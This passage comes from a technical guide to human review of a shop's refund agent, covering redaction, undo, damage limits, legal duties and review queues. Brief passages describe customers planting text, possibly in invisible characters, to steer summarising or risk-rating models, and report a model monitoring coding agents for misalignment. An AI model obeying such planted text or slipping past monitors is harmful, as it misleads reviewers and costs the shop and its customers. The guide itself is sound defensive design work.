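Redaction is harder for `send_email`. The recipient's address is personal data, but the employee first has to check whether the email went to the right person. Suppose the address on order 8812 is `maria.lopez@example.com`, and another customer's is `marta.lopez@example.com`.

| The employee sees | Sent to Maria | Sent to Marta by mistake | Sent to a new address that Maria gave in the chat |
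|---|---|---|---|
| "[removed]" | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| `m•••@example.com` | Looks right | Looks right | Probably looks wrong |
| Tags for all addresses | Matches the order | Doesn't match | Matches the chat but not the order |
| Full addresses | Looks right | Looks wrong to an attentive reader | Matches the chat |

Masking does worst here, because it makes an email sent to the wrong address look correct. Tags show small differences, including a lookalike letter, even more clearly than full addresses do. But the employee can't tell from a tag who received the email, and needs to know that before apologising to anyone.

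The wrapper can therefore compare the addresses itself and show the result in words, such as "recipient matches the order". If they don't match, the employee can click to reveal the full address, which records the employee's name in an access log. This keeps most addresses hidden, since most emails presumably go to the right person.

The problem is more serious in the text of the email, where redaction can hide a mistake by the agent. Suppose the agent pastes the shop's payment key into an email to a customer, and the scan removes the key from the record without leaving a trace. The employee sees an ordinary email and accepts it, not knowing that the customer now has the key. If the scan leaves "[credential removed]" where the key was, the employee can see that the email contained a key and escalate the record, and a developer can replace the key.

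The wrapper has to mark every removal with what kind of value was removed and where it was. The text "[credential removed]" in a message doesn't prove that the wrapper removed anything, because a customer can type it too. The `changes` list in the display copy is more reliable because only the wrapper writes to it. Credentials in outgoing parameters should also trigger an immediate alert, since an employee who opens the queue at 16:30 may be hours too late.

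### Summaries written by a model

With hundreds of records a day, the shop may want a language model to summarise each one. The model would read the same untrusted text as the employee, and HTML escaping wouldn't protect it, because plain English can influence a model without any code. A customer could include a line asking for the refund to be described as routine. Some invisible Unicode characters correspond to ordinary letters, so a person looking at the original message might not see the line.

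The shop can reduce the risk by giving the model no tools and only the display copy, in which hidden characters appear as codes. It should also treat the summary as outside text and escape it. A visible sentence can still mislead the model, so the shop should take the amount, the recipient and the execution status straight from the record and show them next to the summary, where an employee who reads only a few lines will still see the most important facts.

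If another company runs the model, the records leave the shop. OWASP advises legal and security checks before sending log data to third parties.

### Who may read the records, and for how long

The Home Office points out that people who may use a logging system don't automatically have the right to see the personal data in it. At the shop, employees and developers can normally work with the display copy. Only the wrapper and one or two named people need to decrypt the stored copy. OWASP recommends recording all access to logs and reviewing the permissions periodically.

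The records also contain data about employees. Anyone who can search the records can see how many refunds `employee_07` reviewed and how long each review took. OWASP notes that logs can reveal performance information about staff and that monitoring employees may be illegal in some cases. The shop should decide in advance who may use the records to monitor employees, and tell its staff.

OWASP's rule is to keep log data until the required retention period ends, and no longer. The rule covers backups and extracts, so the spreadsheet on a manager's laptop also needs a deletion date. The shop might delete messages and addresses 90 days after the verdict and keep the order number, amount and verdict for two years to study the agent's mistakes. The 90 days should start at the verdict, not at the refund, so that evidence isn't deleted before anyone reviews it. The shop should also not delete anything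 from records with the execution status "unknown" until somebody has settled them.

If a secret still gets into the records, Reyes suggests first determining the scope of the leak, then restricting access, fixing the source and cleaning up every place that holds a copy, including search indexes. The shop should also replace the credential, because it can't know who has already read it.

### Duties under the GDPR and the EU AI Act

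The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies to the shop's review records, whatever kind of AI system produced them, because they contain data about identifiable people. Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation. It also forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires. It doesn't set a fixed period, so the shop has to choose one and be able to justify it.

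The GDPR still applies to records after tags replace the personal details. This replacement is pseudonymisation under the GDPR, and the data remain personal for a shop that holds the key. Customers can request a copy of their data under Article 15, which may include what an employee wrote about them in a review note. Article 17 gives them a right to erasure, with exceptions such as data that the shop needs for a legal claim.

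The EU AI Act's specific rules on logs apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. An agent that handles refunds for a lamp shop would not normally be high-risk, but it probably would be if the shop also let it assess customers' creditworthiness before allowing them to pay in instalments.

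| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system or has it developed under its own name | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, who uses the system professionally | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |

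A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer. The Act's six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 12 requires logs to help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to support monitoring after it goes into use. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and these include the identity of the people who verified the results. A record with hidden phone numbers could therefore still satisfy Article 12 if the remaining fields serve those purposes.

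The Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

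## Which actions may run before anyone has reviewed them

In the wrapper's code, `choose_route` returns "run", "flag" or "hold" for each tool call. By choosing "flag" for refunds, the shop accepts that a wrong one will go out before anyone can stop it. The argument for accepting this has four premises:

1. A person can often judge a result more easily than a proposal.
2. The shop can undo the effect, or has capped the harm in advance.
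3. Review comes soon enough to make a difference.
4. Making the call wait would cost something.

Each of them is true of some calls and false of others.

### Judging results instead of proposals

Patil and colleagues introduced the term "post-facto validation" for language-model agents with code in mind. Few people can read a program and predict everything it will do, but many can check its results. Suppose an agent writes a script that corrects the delivery dates of 200 orders. Checking the script takes a programmer, but any employee can compare a few of the dates before and after it runs.

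This helps much less with the shop's own tools. A request to refund 40 euros on order 8812 is as clear before the payment as after it, and the payment service's response adds little more than a confirmation. Sending an email doesn't change its text either.

Patil and colleagues concede that their preference for checking results over process is "somewhat philosophical", and they don't test it on reviewers. In their example, tasting a cake is probably better than checking the recipe, but for an audit report it may be better to check the process. The process can matter for refunds too. An agent may refund the right amount to the right customer without checking whether the order was still within the returns period, and its next refund may then go to someone who isn't entitled to it.

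They also suggest that more services should offer a dry run, which reports what a call would do without doing it. Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, already has one. With a dry run, an employee can see the predicted result before approving the call, so a reviewer can sometimes make the easier judgement without the agent acting first.

### Undo, compensating action and delayed commit

People mean different things when they call an action "reversible". *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, cites a strict definition from planning theory, under which an action is reversible only if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state.

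| | Undo | Compensating action | Delayed commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Restores the state before the call | Offsets the effect without erasing it | Prepares the effect and releases it later |
| Example | Cancelling the refund before 15:00 | Asking the customer to return the 40 euros | Holding an email on the mail server for 30 seconds |
| What can go wrong | The deadline passes, or other changes depend on the call | The customer doesn't cooperate | Nobody looks before the release |

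The refund on order 8812 moves from the first column to the second at 15:00, when the shop can no longer cancel it.

An undo can also lose its value even when it has no deadline. Suppose the agent deactivates Maria's account by mistake at 14:02. She can't log in, so she opens a second account and places an order. At 16:30 the employee can still reactivate the first account, but Maria now has two accounts, and her order is in the wrong one.

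Delayed commit prevents such tangles because nothing has happened yet, which is also why a delayed call isn't under flag-for-review until its release.

### How GoEx reverses actions

Patil and colleagues recognise that the risk of unintended effects could be a "non-starter in many applications". They propose making actions reversible where possible and limiting the harm where it isn't. Their system, GoEx, runs actions that a language model generates. For calls to web services, it keeps a table of actions and their undo actions. When a user wants to reverse a call, GoEx looks in the table and, if it finds nothing, asks the model to write the reverse call. It then records whether the reversal worked, so that the model can be "wrong at most once". Even one failed reversal may be too many if the call deleted an account. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict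 the agent to the actions in it.

A reversal sometimes needs specific arguments as well as the name of the function that undoes the action. Patil and colleagues point out that a function for deleting Slack messages may take the number of messages as a parameter, so a reversal with the wrong number would leave the message in place or delete others too. Similarly, the shop's `cancel_refund` needs the reference `rf_3051`, which doesn't exist until the refund has run, so the wrapper has to save it from the result.

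GoEx offers two methods for databases:

- With reversal, the change takes effect at once and the model writes a second operation to reverse it. Other users can carry on working, but the second operation may be wrong. GoEx therefore tries both operations on a small imitation of the database, which the model also creates, and shows the user the outcome.
- With versioning, GoEx leaves the database transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back. The database guarantees the rollback, at a higher cost in performance.

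The test for reversal can pass an operation that would fail to restore the real database. Suppose an operation sets the delivery date of every September order to 8 September. If the imitation database contains only one order, delivered on 2 September, a second operation that sets the date back to 2 September passes the test. In the real database, it would give hundreds of orders the same wrong date.

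Patil and colleagues discuss versioning as part of post-facto validation. It is safer, but it is a delayed commit, because the employee sees a result that hasn't taken effect for anyone else. A transaction left open from 14:02 to 16:30 could also stop other employees from changing the same orders.

GoEx uses Git, the version control system, to return files to an earlier state. Git can't track changes outside the directory where it was set up, so GoEx confines the agent to that directory.

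A sent email can't be undone, so GoEx instead uses what the paper calls damage confinement, which means limiting the worst case. The version in the paper does this through access rights. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and releases only that service's credentials, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't give the agent access to the user's bank. This wouldn't prevent the mistake in the paper's running example, where an assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person, because the assistant needs permission to send emails. The shop's agent likewise needs access to payments all day. Access rights that allow a refund of 40 euros also allow one of 4,000, so the shop needs limits on amounts too.

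### Undo in newer agent systems

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 adapt the saga, a database technique from 1987 that splits a long job into steps and gives each step a compensating step to counteract its effects. *SagaLLM* (2025) saves each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning. If a job fails, it uses the dependencies between steps to choose the order in which to run the compensating steps. This goes beyond GoEx, which pairs individual actions with their reversals. If the shop's agent has issued a refund and emailed the customer about it, cancelling the refund makes the email false, so the shop has to deal with the email as well as the refund.

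*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) also saves a record before each tool runs, and it looks up the tool's compensating action in pairs that developers define. If it finds none, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. At the shop, this would treat `send_email` like `look_up_order`. The review record wouldn't distinguish them either, because its `undo` group would be `null` for both. Whether a tool has side effects therefore needs its own entry, written by a developer who knows the tool.

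*Cordon* (2026) uses delayed commit for effects outside the system. The agent's changes to local data go into a reversible workspace, and outgoing effects go into a holding area. Software then checks the whole task against its constraints and either releases everything or aborts. This would help with the earlier case of an email that promises a refund the shop then doesn't make, because a failed check would stop both the email and the refund. The payment service could still refuse the refund after both are released, leaving the customer with a false promise.

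*Agentic Transaction* (2026) similarly defines a task as one that commits only if it meets the required conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for the task's effects so that no invalid side effects remain. No system can guarantee that for an email the customer has read.

*NaSh* (2025) proposes a more modest improvement, in which a service would return an "undo context" with each response, containing the conditions for an undo and the information needed to start one. A service that calls others would pass on the earliest deadline among them. The `undo` group in the shop's record has the same purpose, but today a developer has to find the 15:00 deadline and enter it by hand. The proposal also allows for services that can reverse an action but not the payment for it.

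*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what the agent knows from what it has changed. Software can always roll back what the agent knows by cutting the conversation short, but it can only partly roll back what the agent has changed. Confusing the two is dangerous. For example, if a developer removes the faulty part of a conversation and restarts the agent, the agent has no record of a refund it issued in that part and may issue it again.

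Research on AI agents still rarely includes a working way to undo actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found some form of rollback in 27 of them and describes undoing outside effects such as payments as rarer still. The survey covers agents with persistent memory, so it is weak evidence about payment software, where cancellations are routine.

*SagaLLM* and *RAC* start compensating when software detects a failure, but a refund that an employee rejects at 16:30 usually ran without any error. The shop therefore has to build its own step that runs the saved undo operation after a rejection.

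### Two older precedents

This debate in computer security predates language models. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) describes "optimistic" access control, in which a system grants questionable requests at once and an administrator checks them afterwards. In the paper's example, somebody arrives early with a deadline, finds the printer misconfigured and can't reach the administrator. An optimistic system would let them edit the printer's settings but still block actions that the organisation has classed as dangerous.

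Povey requires an administrator to certify that each permitted operation has a compensating one that returns the data to a valid state, and the system must write both to an append-only log. Povey also assumes trustworthy users who rarely need such access, and lists punishment among the possible responses to misuse. The shop's agent, however, makes refunds all day, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter software. Povey concludes that the risk of fraud outweighs the benefit of optimism in accounting and financial systems, but is more favourable to optimism in collaborative work under time pressure, such as health care.

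Apache's Commit-Then-Review policy provides actual figures. *Commit-then-Review 1998*, a slide on its introduction, lists the problems that led to it, including fragmented developer time and a mismatch between reviews and working time. Rigby, German and Storey (2008), in *Open source software peer review practices*, compared the policy with Apache's Review-Then-Commit and judged the project's reviews efficient and effective. An extended study, Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, covers more projects and gives these results for review after the change:

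- At Apache, about 2,600 of 32,000 changes (8%) received a reply. Developers there normally reply only if they have something to add, so a reply suggests a possible problem.
- Across four projects, half of the first replies came within 1.9 to 4.0 hours, depending on the project. Only 2 to 3% of the issues came up after more than a week.
- Months with more changes also had more reviews (a correlation of 0.80 at Apache), which suggests that reviewers kept up.
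- Reviews at Apache took 37% less time after the change than before it, once the statistical model allowed for differences such as the size of the change.

So review after the fact can be quick, but the figures cover only problems that somebody raised. For the other 92% of Apache's changes, the data don't show whether a colleague read the change and found nothing wrong or nobody read it. The policy also applied to trusted developers, who had typically been with their projects for one and a half to three and a half years. Developers can take a bad change out of the shared code, often before it reaches any user in a release, but a refund has no such interval before it takes effect.

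### The case for pre-approval

Pre-approval prevents a wrong refund if the reviewer recognises the mistake. Under flag-for-review, the reviewer has to recognise the same mistake and then undo the refund successfully before the deadline, and the customer may have to cooperate. The shop's tool calls are about as easy to judge before they run as after, so running them first doesn't help the reviewer spot mistakes and makes those mistakes harder to correct.

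Reviewers may also judge an action less well after it has run. Refusing a proposed refund takes one click, but rejecting a completed one means writing to a customer and asking for the money back. This gives an employee with a full queue a reason to approve a refund they might have refused beforehand.

Some of the harm also falls on people who never agreed to the arrangement. Patil and colleagues describe damage confinement as reflecting how much risk the user will tolerate. In their example, someone may accept a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to their bank account. The shop can accept a risk to its own 40 euros, but it can't so easily accept the risk that a customer loses an account with years of invoices or that a stranger reads the customer's address.

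According to InfoQ's *A case study of Apache peer/code review processes* (2007), commercial software teams also tend to review code changes before making them, because they would rather lose a good change than let in a bad one.

However, waiting for review delays refunds, and the length of the delay depends mainly on the shop's opening hours. A bank may take days to credit a refund, so a customer might not notice another ten minutes. But if employees work from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays and customers write at all hours, a request at 17:05 on Friday waits until Monday. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) compares overly tight access to a denial of service for people who are trying to do their jobs. A weekend is a long wait for a small, justified refund. Whether it is worth delaying every honest customer to stop a few mistakes depends on how large the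 mistakes can get.

### What a day of refunds puts at risk

Suppose the agent issues 20 refunds an hour around the clock, 5% of them are wrong, each is for 40 euros and the review lag is 24 hours. Before the first verdict arrives, the agent has paid out

20 × 0.05 × 40 × 24 = 960 euros

in 24 wrong refunds. If the shop can recover 80% of the money, it loses the remaining 20%, or 192 euros.

If version 14 of the agent misreads one rule and a developer fixes it as soon as the first rejection arrives, the shop's total exposure is 960 euros, and halving the review lag halves it. If the mistakes have no common cause, the agent keeps making them and the shop loses 192 euros every day. Faster review then helps only if the shop recovers a larger share of the money as a result, for example because more refunds can still be cancelled.

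The estimate also assumes that reviewers notice every wrong refund. Let E be the amount wrongly paid, c the share of mistakes that reviewers catch and q the share of the money that the shop recovers after a catch. The loss is then

E × (1 − c × q)

With c = 0.5, the shop loses 576 euros a day. Pre-approval with equally attentive reviewers would let through half of the mistakes and lose the shop 480 euros a day. Pre-approval would therefore save 96 euros a day, compared with 192 if reviewers caught everything. The fewer mistakes reviewers catch, the less the shop gains by making its customers wait. A later section examines how many they catch in practice.

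The 80% recovery rate is the least certain number. An honest customer who receives 40 euros too much will often return it. Someone who made up a claim about a broken lamp will withdraw the money the same day, and a lawyer's letter demanding it back would cost more than the refund. If half of the wrong refunds go to fraudsters and the shop recovers nothing from them, it can recover at most 50% overall. The error rate will also rise above 5% once people discover that the agent pays small claims without asking anyone, so Povey's warning about fraud applies here.

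### Damage limits

A damage limit is a cap, set in advance, on the harm that a call or a series of calls can do. The wrapper holds any refund that would exceed a limit for approval. The shop needs several limits because each covers a different way of losing money.

| Limit on refunds | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 euros per call | A refund of 4,000 euros instead of 40 | Repeated small refunds |
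| 50 euros per order | Two 40-euro refunds on order 8812 | One customer with complaints about many orders |
| 100 euros per customer in 30 days | A customer who has learned what to write | The same person with several accounts |
| 2,000 euros in unreviewed refunds | A fault that affects everyone | Losses up to the limit |

The last limit is the one that changes the estimate most. Suppose an update makes every refund wrong:

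| Situation | Wrongly paid before a verdict | Lost if the shop recovers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong, 24-hour lag | 960 euros | 192 euros |
| 5% wrong, 4-hour lag | 160 euros | 32 euros |
| All wrong, 24-hour lag | 19,200 euros | 3,840 euros |
| All wrong, with the 2,000-euro limit | 2,000 euros | 400 euros |

A low limit on total damage holds up most refunds when review is slow. The agent normally pays out 800 euros an hour, most of it correctly, so it reaches the 2,000-euro limit after two and a half hours. With a review lag of 24 hours, it could issue only about a tenth of its refunds without approval. To issue the rest without approval, the shop would have to raise the limit to 19,200 euros and accept the outcome in the third row of the table, or review every two and a half hours, about the time between the refund at 14:02 and the employee's arrival at 16:30.

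Each verdict frees up part of the 2,000 euros, so an employee who clicks "accept" without reading lets the agent pay out more. A second limit, on the total paid per day, should therefore stay fixed whatever the reviewers do.

### Why an average hides rare disasters

The same calculation works badly for `delete_account`. Suppose the agent deletes ten accounts a day, and one deletion in 10,000 removes the account of a business customer whose departure costs the shop 50,000 euros. The expected loss is 10 × 0.0001 × 50,000 = 50 euros a day, about a quarter of that from refunds, which makes deletions look safer.

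However, the shop loses nothing on most days and 50,000 euros on a rare day. The chance of at least one such day within a year is 1 − 0.9999^3650, or about 31%. If the shop has 30,000 euros in the bank, that loss may put it out of business, even though the average loss is low.

The shop also couldn't know that the error rate is one in 10,000. A run of 1,000 deletions without a mistake rules out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3 in 1,000. That is 30 times higher than one in 10,000, and the expected loss at that rate is 1,500 euros a day. The calculation also treats mistakes as independent, although one misunderstood instruction could lead the agent to delete a whole list of accounts. For actions like this, the shop should consider the worst outcome a call could have. If the shop couldn't survive that outcome, a person should decide before the call runs.

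### Sorting the four tools

These considerations lead to the following rules for the shop:

| Tool | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `look_up_order` | Run, for the customer's own orders | It changes nothing, and the customer may see the answer |
| `issue_refund` | Run and flag within the limits, otherwise hold | The shop can bear the largest possible loss |
| `send_email` | Run and flag if it goes to the address on file, otherwise hold | A correction can repair most mistakes, but not a disclosure to a stranger |
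| `delete_account` | Hold | One call can do lasting harm to a customer |

In code:

```python
from decimal import Decimal

def choose_route(name, params):
    if name == "look_up_order" and is_customers_own(params["order"]):
        return "run"
    if name == "issue_refund" and params["currency"] == "EUR":
        order, amount = params["order"], Decimal(params["amount"])
        if (0 < amount <= 50
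                and refunded_on_order(order) + amount <= 50
                and refunded_to_customer() + amount <= 100
                and unreviewed_refunds() + amount <= 2000
                and refunded_today() + amount <= 20000
                and not refused_before(order)):
            return "flag"
    if name == "send_email" and params["to"] == address_on_file():
        if emails_today() < 5 and not contains_secret(params):
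            return "flag"
    return "hold"
```

The smaller functions read the shop's database and the current session. The totals have to include refunds with the status "started" or "unknown", since the money may have gone out. Parallel calls can together exceed a limit, so the wrapper has to run these checks inside the locked transaction that writes the "started" record. `refused_before` covers the case where an agent asks for 60 euros, is refused and then asks for 40.

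The function holds calls to any tool it doesn't recognise. A new tool's calls should at least go in the review queue, but until somebody has established what the tool can do, its first call may cause damage before anyone reviews it.

Emails are the hardest to sort, because the same tool can send a harmless message or a serious one. A second email can correct a wrong delivery date, even if the customer has read the first, but it can't undo sending Maria's address and order history to Marta. The function therefore checks the recipient and scans for credentials before sending. It can't check whether the text contains another customer's details or promises something the shop doesn't offer. The shop can reduce these risks by giving the agent fixed templates for common messages and holding all other emails for review.

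A single lookup, by contrast, is harmless, but many together may not be. If someone gets an agent to look up 10,000 orders, the agent is copying the customer database, even though it changes nothing. Requiring each order to belong to the customer in the chat prevents this more reliably than a reviewer could, because no single lookup would seem alarming. Similarly, the limit of five emails a day keeps a malfunctioning agent from flooding one customer with messages that each seem polite.

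The shop can also redesign a tool so that it qualifies for a more convenient route. Suppose `delete_account` only deactivates the account, and a separate job erases the data 14 days later, but only if a person has accepted the call. The deactivation can then run at once and go into the review queue, because an employee can reverse it with little harm. If the customer has requested erasure under the GDPR, the waiting period and the review have to fit within the legal deadline.

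### How AWS would sort the same calls

Under AWS's three-tier reliability guidance, low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions run with notice to an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions need approval. AWS's security guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is stricter. As a baseline, only read-only operations run without approval, even low-risk changes need one reviewer's approval, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need tighter approval.

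| Call | Reliability tiers | Security baseline | The shop's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order 8812 | Autonomous | Autonomous | Run |
| Refund 40 euros | Notify or approve | Stricter approval | Run and flag |
| Email the customer | Approve | Stricter approval | Run and flag |
| Delete the account | Approve | Stricter approval | Hold |

How the reliability tiers classify the refund depends on whether the shop counts money it can probably get back as reversible. A strict reading of the tiers requires approval even for an order confirmation email, because nobody can unsend it. The shop's rules are looser because they also depend on how much harm an irreversible action can do, and a confirmation can do almost none.

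Under the security baseline, a reviewer can loosen the rules by approving a narrow pattern once, such as refunds of up to 50 euros on delivered orders. Later calls that match the pattern run without a new approval. AWS advises tying each grant to specific parameters, making it revocable, and either excluding higher-risk operations or requiring someone to reconfirm the grant at set intervals. A shop could treat its refund rule as such a grant and have a manager decide each month whether to renew it, based on the verdicts from the review queue.

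AWS also warns against letting a language model that reads the same untrusted text decide how risky a call is, since a customer could write a message that causes the model to give a low rating. The final decision should come from fixed rules. `choose_route` follows this advice, because it compares amounts, addresses and totals and never reads the customer's message about the lamp.

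## How the review queue is filled, ordered and emptied

At the shop, `choose_route` puts every refund and email that runs without approval into the review queue. This works as long as employees can read every record. A busier shop has to leave some records out of the queue, and those calls get only plain logging, which nobody has to read.

### What goes into the queue

A shop can choose records in four ways, and most will need a combination.

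| Selection | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every side effect | All refunds, emails and deletions | Harmful lookups, such as one that shows a customer someone else's order |
| Fixed rules | For example, refunds above 30 euros | Mistakes that nobody anticipated, and a wrong refund of 29 euros |
| A model's judgement | A refund that doesn't fit the customer's complaint | Mistakes that the model also makes, and text written to mislead it |
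| A random sample of the rest | Any kind of mistake, some of the time | Most individual mistakes |

OpenAI uses a model to monitor its internal coding agents. According to the trade news site IT Brief UK, the monitor examines the agents' tool use and internal reasoning within 30 minutes of the end of a session, assigns a category and a severity, and alerts people to suspicious cases. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that in about five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions and escalated about 1,000 to people, many of them deliberate tests. That is about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read. AiNews adds that the monitor did better than employees' reports, but this comparison can't reveal cases that both the monitor and the employees missed.

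AWS recommends automatically filtering out policy violations first, so that people review only the ambiguous cases. This advice is for approval queues, where filtering out a bad call also stops it. Under flag-for-review, the agent has already paid the refund before anyone reviews it, so a filter would hide the refunds that somebody has to follow up. Clear violations should therefore go at the top of the queue.

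### What a random sample can measure

Suppose the agent makes 8,400 calls with side effects in a week. Rules and a model flag 400 of them, and reviewers find that 80 of those are wrong. The shop can't tell from this how many of the other 8,000 are wrong, so an employee reads 400 of them, chosen at random, and finds four mistakes. That 1% error rate suggests about 80 wrong calls among the 8,000, so the flags found only about half of the week's mistakes.

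The estimate is rough because four mistakes in 400 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.5%, or roughly 20 to 200 wrong calls. The estimate also assumes that employees recognise every mistake. If they recognise only half, the true number is about twice as high.

The software should draw the sample at random after each call has run, so that neither the agent nor a customer can predict which calls a person will read. If it took every tenth call instead, and the agent always issued a refund and then sent an email, the sample would contain only emails. The wrapper should also store the sampling rate in the record's `flag` group, because the shop needs it for the estimate if the rate changes later.

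The sample also helps improve the model that flags calls. Langfuse, which makes monitoring software for language-model applications, suggests measuring how often a judging model agrees with human reviewers and calibrating it against their labels. If the shop used only flagged calls for this, it would learn about false alarms but not the mistakes the model overlooked.

### What a random sample can catch

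A sample is much worse at catching a particular mistake than at estimating how many there are. Let f be the share of calls that people review and d the chance that a reviewer recognises a harmful call. The chance of catching any one harmful call is then f·d, and the chance of missing it is 1 − f·d. If the agent makes k harmful calls and each has the same independent chance, the chance of catching at least one is

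1 − (1 − f·d)^k

With a 10% sample (f = 0.1), this gives:

| | One harmful call | Ten harmful calls | Calls needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recognise all harm (d = 1) | 10% | 65% | 22 |
| Reviewers recognise half (d = 0.5) | 5% | 40% | 45 |

At 40 euros each, 22 wrong refunds cost 880 euros and 45 cost 1,800.

The formula overestimates the chance of detection if reviewers keep missing the same kind of mistake. Suppose they always notice a wrong order number and never notice a refund for the wrong item. If both mistakes are equally common, d is 0.5 on average, but the chance of catching the second kind stays at zero however often the agent repeats it.

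Sampling also conflicts with one of the shop's damage limits. The wrapper holds new refunds once 2,000 euros in refunds are unreviewed. Refunds outside the sample stay unreviewed, so after 50 of them, at 40 euros each, the wrapper would hold every later refund. A shop that samples its refunds has to leave the unsampled ones out of this total, and then depends mainly on its daily limit to contain a fault that affects everyone.

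### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose the agent issues 20 refunds and sends 30 emails an hour, and each record takes three minutes to review. Reviewing an hour's records then takes 150 minutes, which requires 2.5 reviewers. Two reviewers can handle only 40 records an hour, so the backlog grows by ten an hour and reaches 80 by the end of an eight-hour day. If the agent also works at night, it produces 1,200 records a day. Reviewing them takes 60 hours, or 7.5 eight-hour shifts every day, including weekends.

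Capacity for exactly 50 records an hour wouldn't be enough either, because records arrive unevenly and reviewers can't save spare time from a quiet hour for a busy one. With three reviewers who do nothing else, a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying review times gives an average wait of about four minutes. If each reviewer spends only 45 minutes of every hour on the queue, the shop needs four reviewers.

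The shop can work out the average wait from the length of the queue, using Little's law:

L = λW

The average wait in hours is W = L ÷ λ, where L is the average number of waiting records and λ is the number that arrive per hour. With an average of 100 records waiting and 50 arriving per hour, the average wait is 100 ÷ 50 = 2 hours. The review itself adds three minutes to the review lag.

The law follows from counting the waiting time in two ways. If 50 records arrive each hour and each waits two hours, each hour's arrivals add 100 record-hours of waiting. A queue that always holds 100 records accumulates the same amount each hour.

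The same calculation works in euros. The agent refunds 800 euros an hour, so a two-hour wait means an average of 1,600 euros in unreviewed refunds. That leaves room for only ten more 40-euro refunds before the wrapper reaches the 2,000-euro limit and starts holding refunds.

Little's law concerns long-run averages and doesn't apply to a backlog that keeps growing. It also doesn't show how waiting times vary between records. An average of two hours could mean that reviewers read most records within minutes and leave a few for days. AWS advises monitoring the depth of the queue, and the shop should also monitor the age of the oldest record in it.

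### Which record comes first

Suppose an employee opens the queue at 14:53 and can finish two reviews before 15:00, when the payment service stops accepting cancellations. Four records are waiting:

| Record | Ran at | Severity | Undo deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmation email | 13:10 | Low | None |
| Email that seems to contain another customer's address | 13:40 | High | None |
| Refund of 40 euros on order 8812 | 14:02 | Medium | 15:00 |
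| Refund of 25 euros | 14:20 | Medium | 15:00 |

The order of the queue decides which two the employee reads in time:

| Order | Read before 15:00 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Both emails | The shop can no longer cancel either refund |
| Severity, then arrival | The email with the address and the refund on order 8812 | The smaller refund misses its deadline |
| Undo deadline | Both refunds | The possible disclosure waits |

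Ordering by arrival is simple and prevents old records from being forgotten, but a serious new record waits behind the whole backlog. Ordering by severity avoids this if the severity estimate is right, but a rule or a model has to make that estimate before anyone has read the record.

Ordering the queue by deadline saves less money on refunds than it seems to. If 5% of refunds are wrong and the shop recovers 80% of the money after the deadline, missing the deadline on a 40-euro refund costs an average of 0.05 × 0.2 × 40 = 0.40 euros. In the example, the email waits only a few minutes longer, but with a hundred refunds ahead of it, it would wait for hours to save the shop an average of 40 euros. A strict deadline order also wastes time on records whose deadlines will pass before the review ends, such as a refund with one minute left when the review takes three.

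This shop could sensibly review the most severe records first, then those with a deadline that a reviewer can still meet, and then the rest by age. If all reviews take equally long, the order affects which records wait longer but not the average wait.

Ordering by severity creates a problem when the shop has too few reviewers. Two people read 40 of the 50 records that arrive each hour, so they never reach the ten least severe. Those ten will include most of the random sample, since no rule or model found anything wrong with it. The shop should therefore reserve a few reviews an hour for the sample so that it can still estimate how many mistakes the flags miss.

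### Grouping and claiming records

If a conversation led to a refund and two emails, it makes sense for one person to review all three, so they read the conversation only once. Suppose two of the three minutes per record are spent reading the conversation, and the 50 records an hour come from 20 conversations. Reading each conversation once then takes 40 minutes and judging the records takes 50. The total falls from 150 minutes to 90, which requires 1.5 reviewers instead of 2.5.

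Existing products support this. Langfuse's *Sessions in annotation queues* (2025) announces queue items containing a whole session, and LangChain allows items that cover a whole thread. For flag-for-review, each call in the group still needs its own verdict, because a correct email can follow a wrong refund. The shop also shouldn't wait for the conversation to end before queuing the group, since a customer who replies the next morning would delay the review of today's refund.

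Two people shouldn't review the same record by accident, so a reviewer has to claim it first. The claim can be a new row in the table of review events, which already rejects a second event with the same number:

```python
def claim(record_id, last_number, person):
    try:
        with db:
            db.execute("""INSERT INTO review_events
                          VALUES (?, ?, ?, ?, 'in review', NULL, NULL)""",
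                       (record_id, last_number + 1, now(), person))
        return True
    except sqlite3.IntegrityError:
        return False                     # a colleague was faster
```

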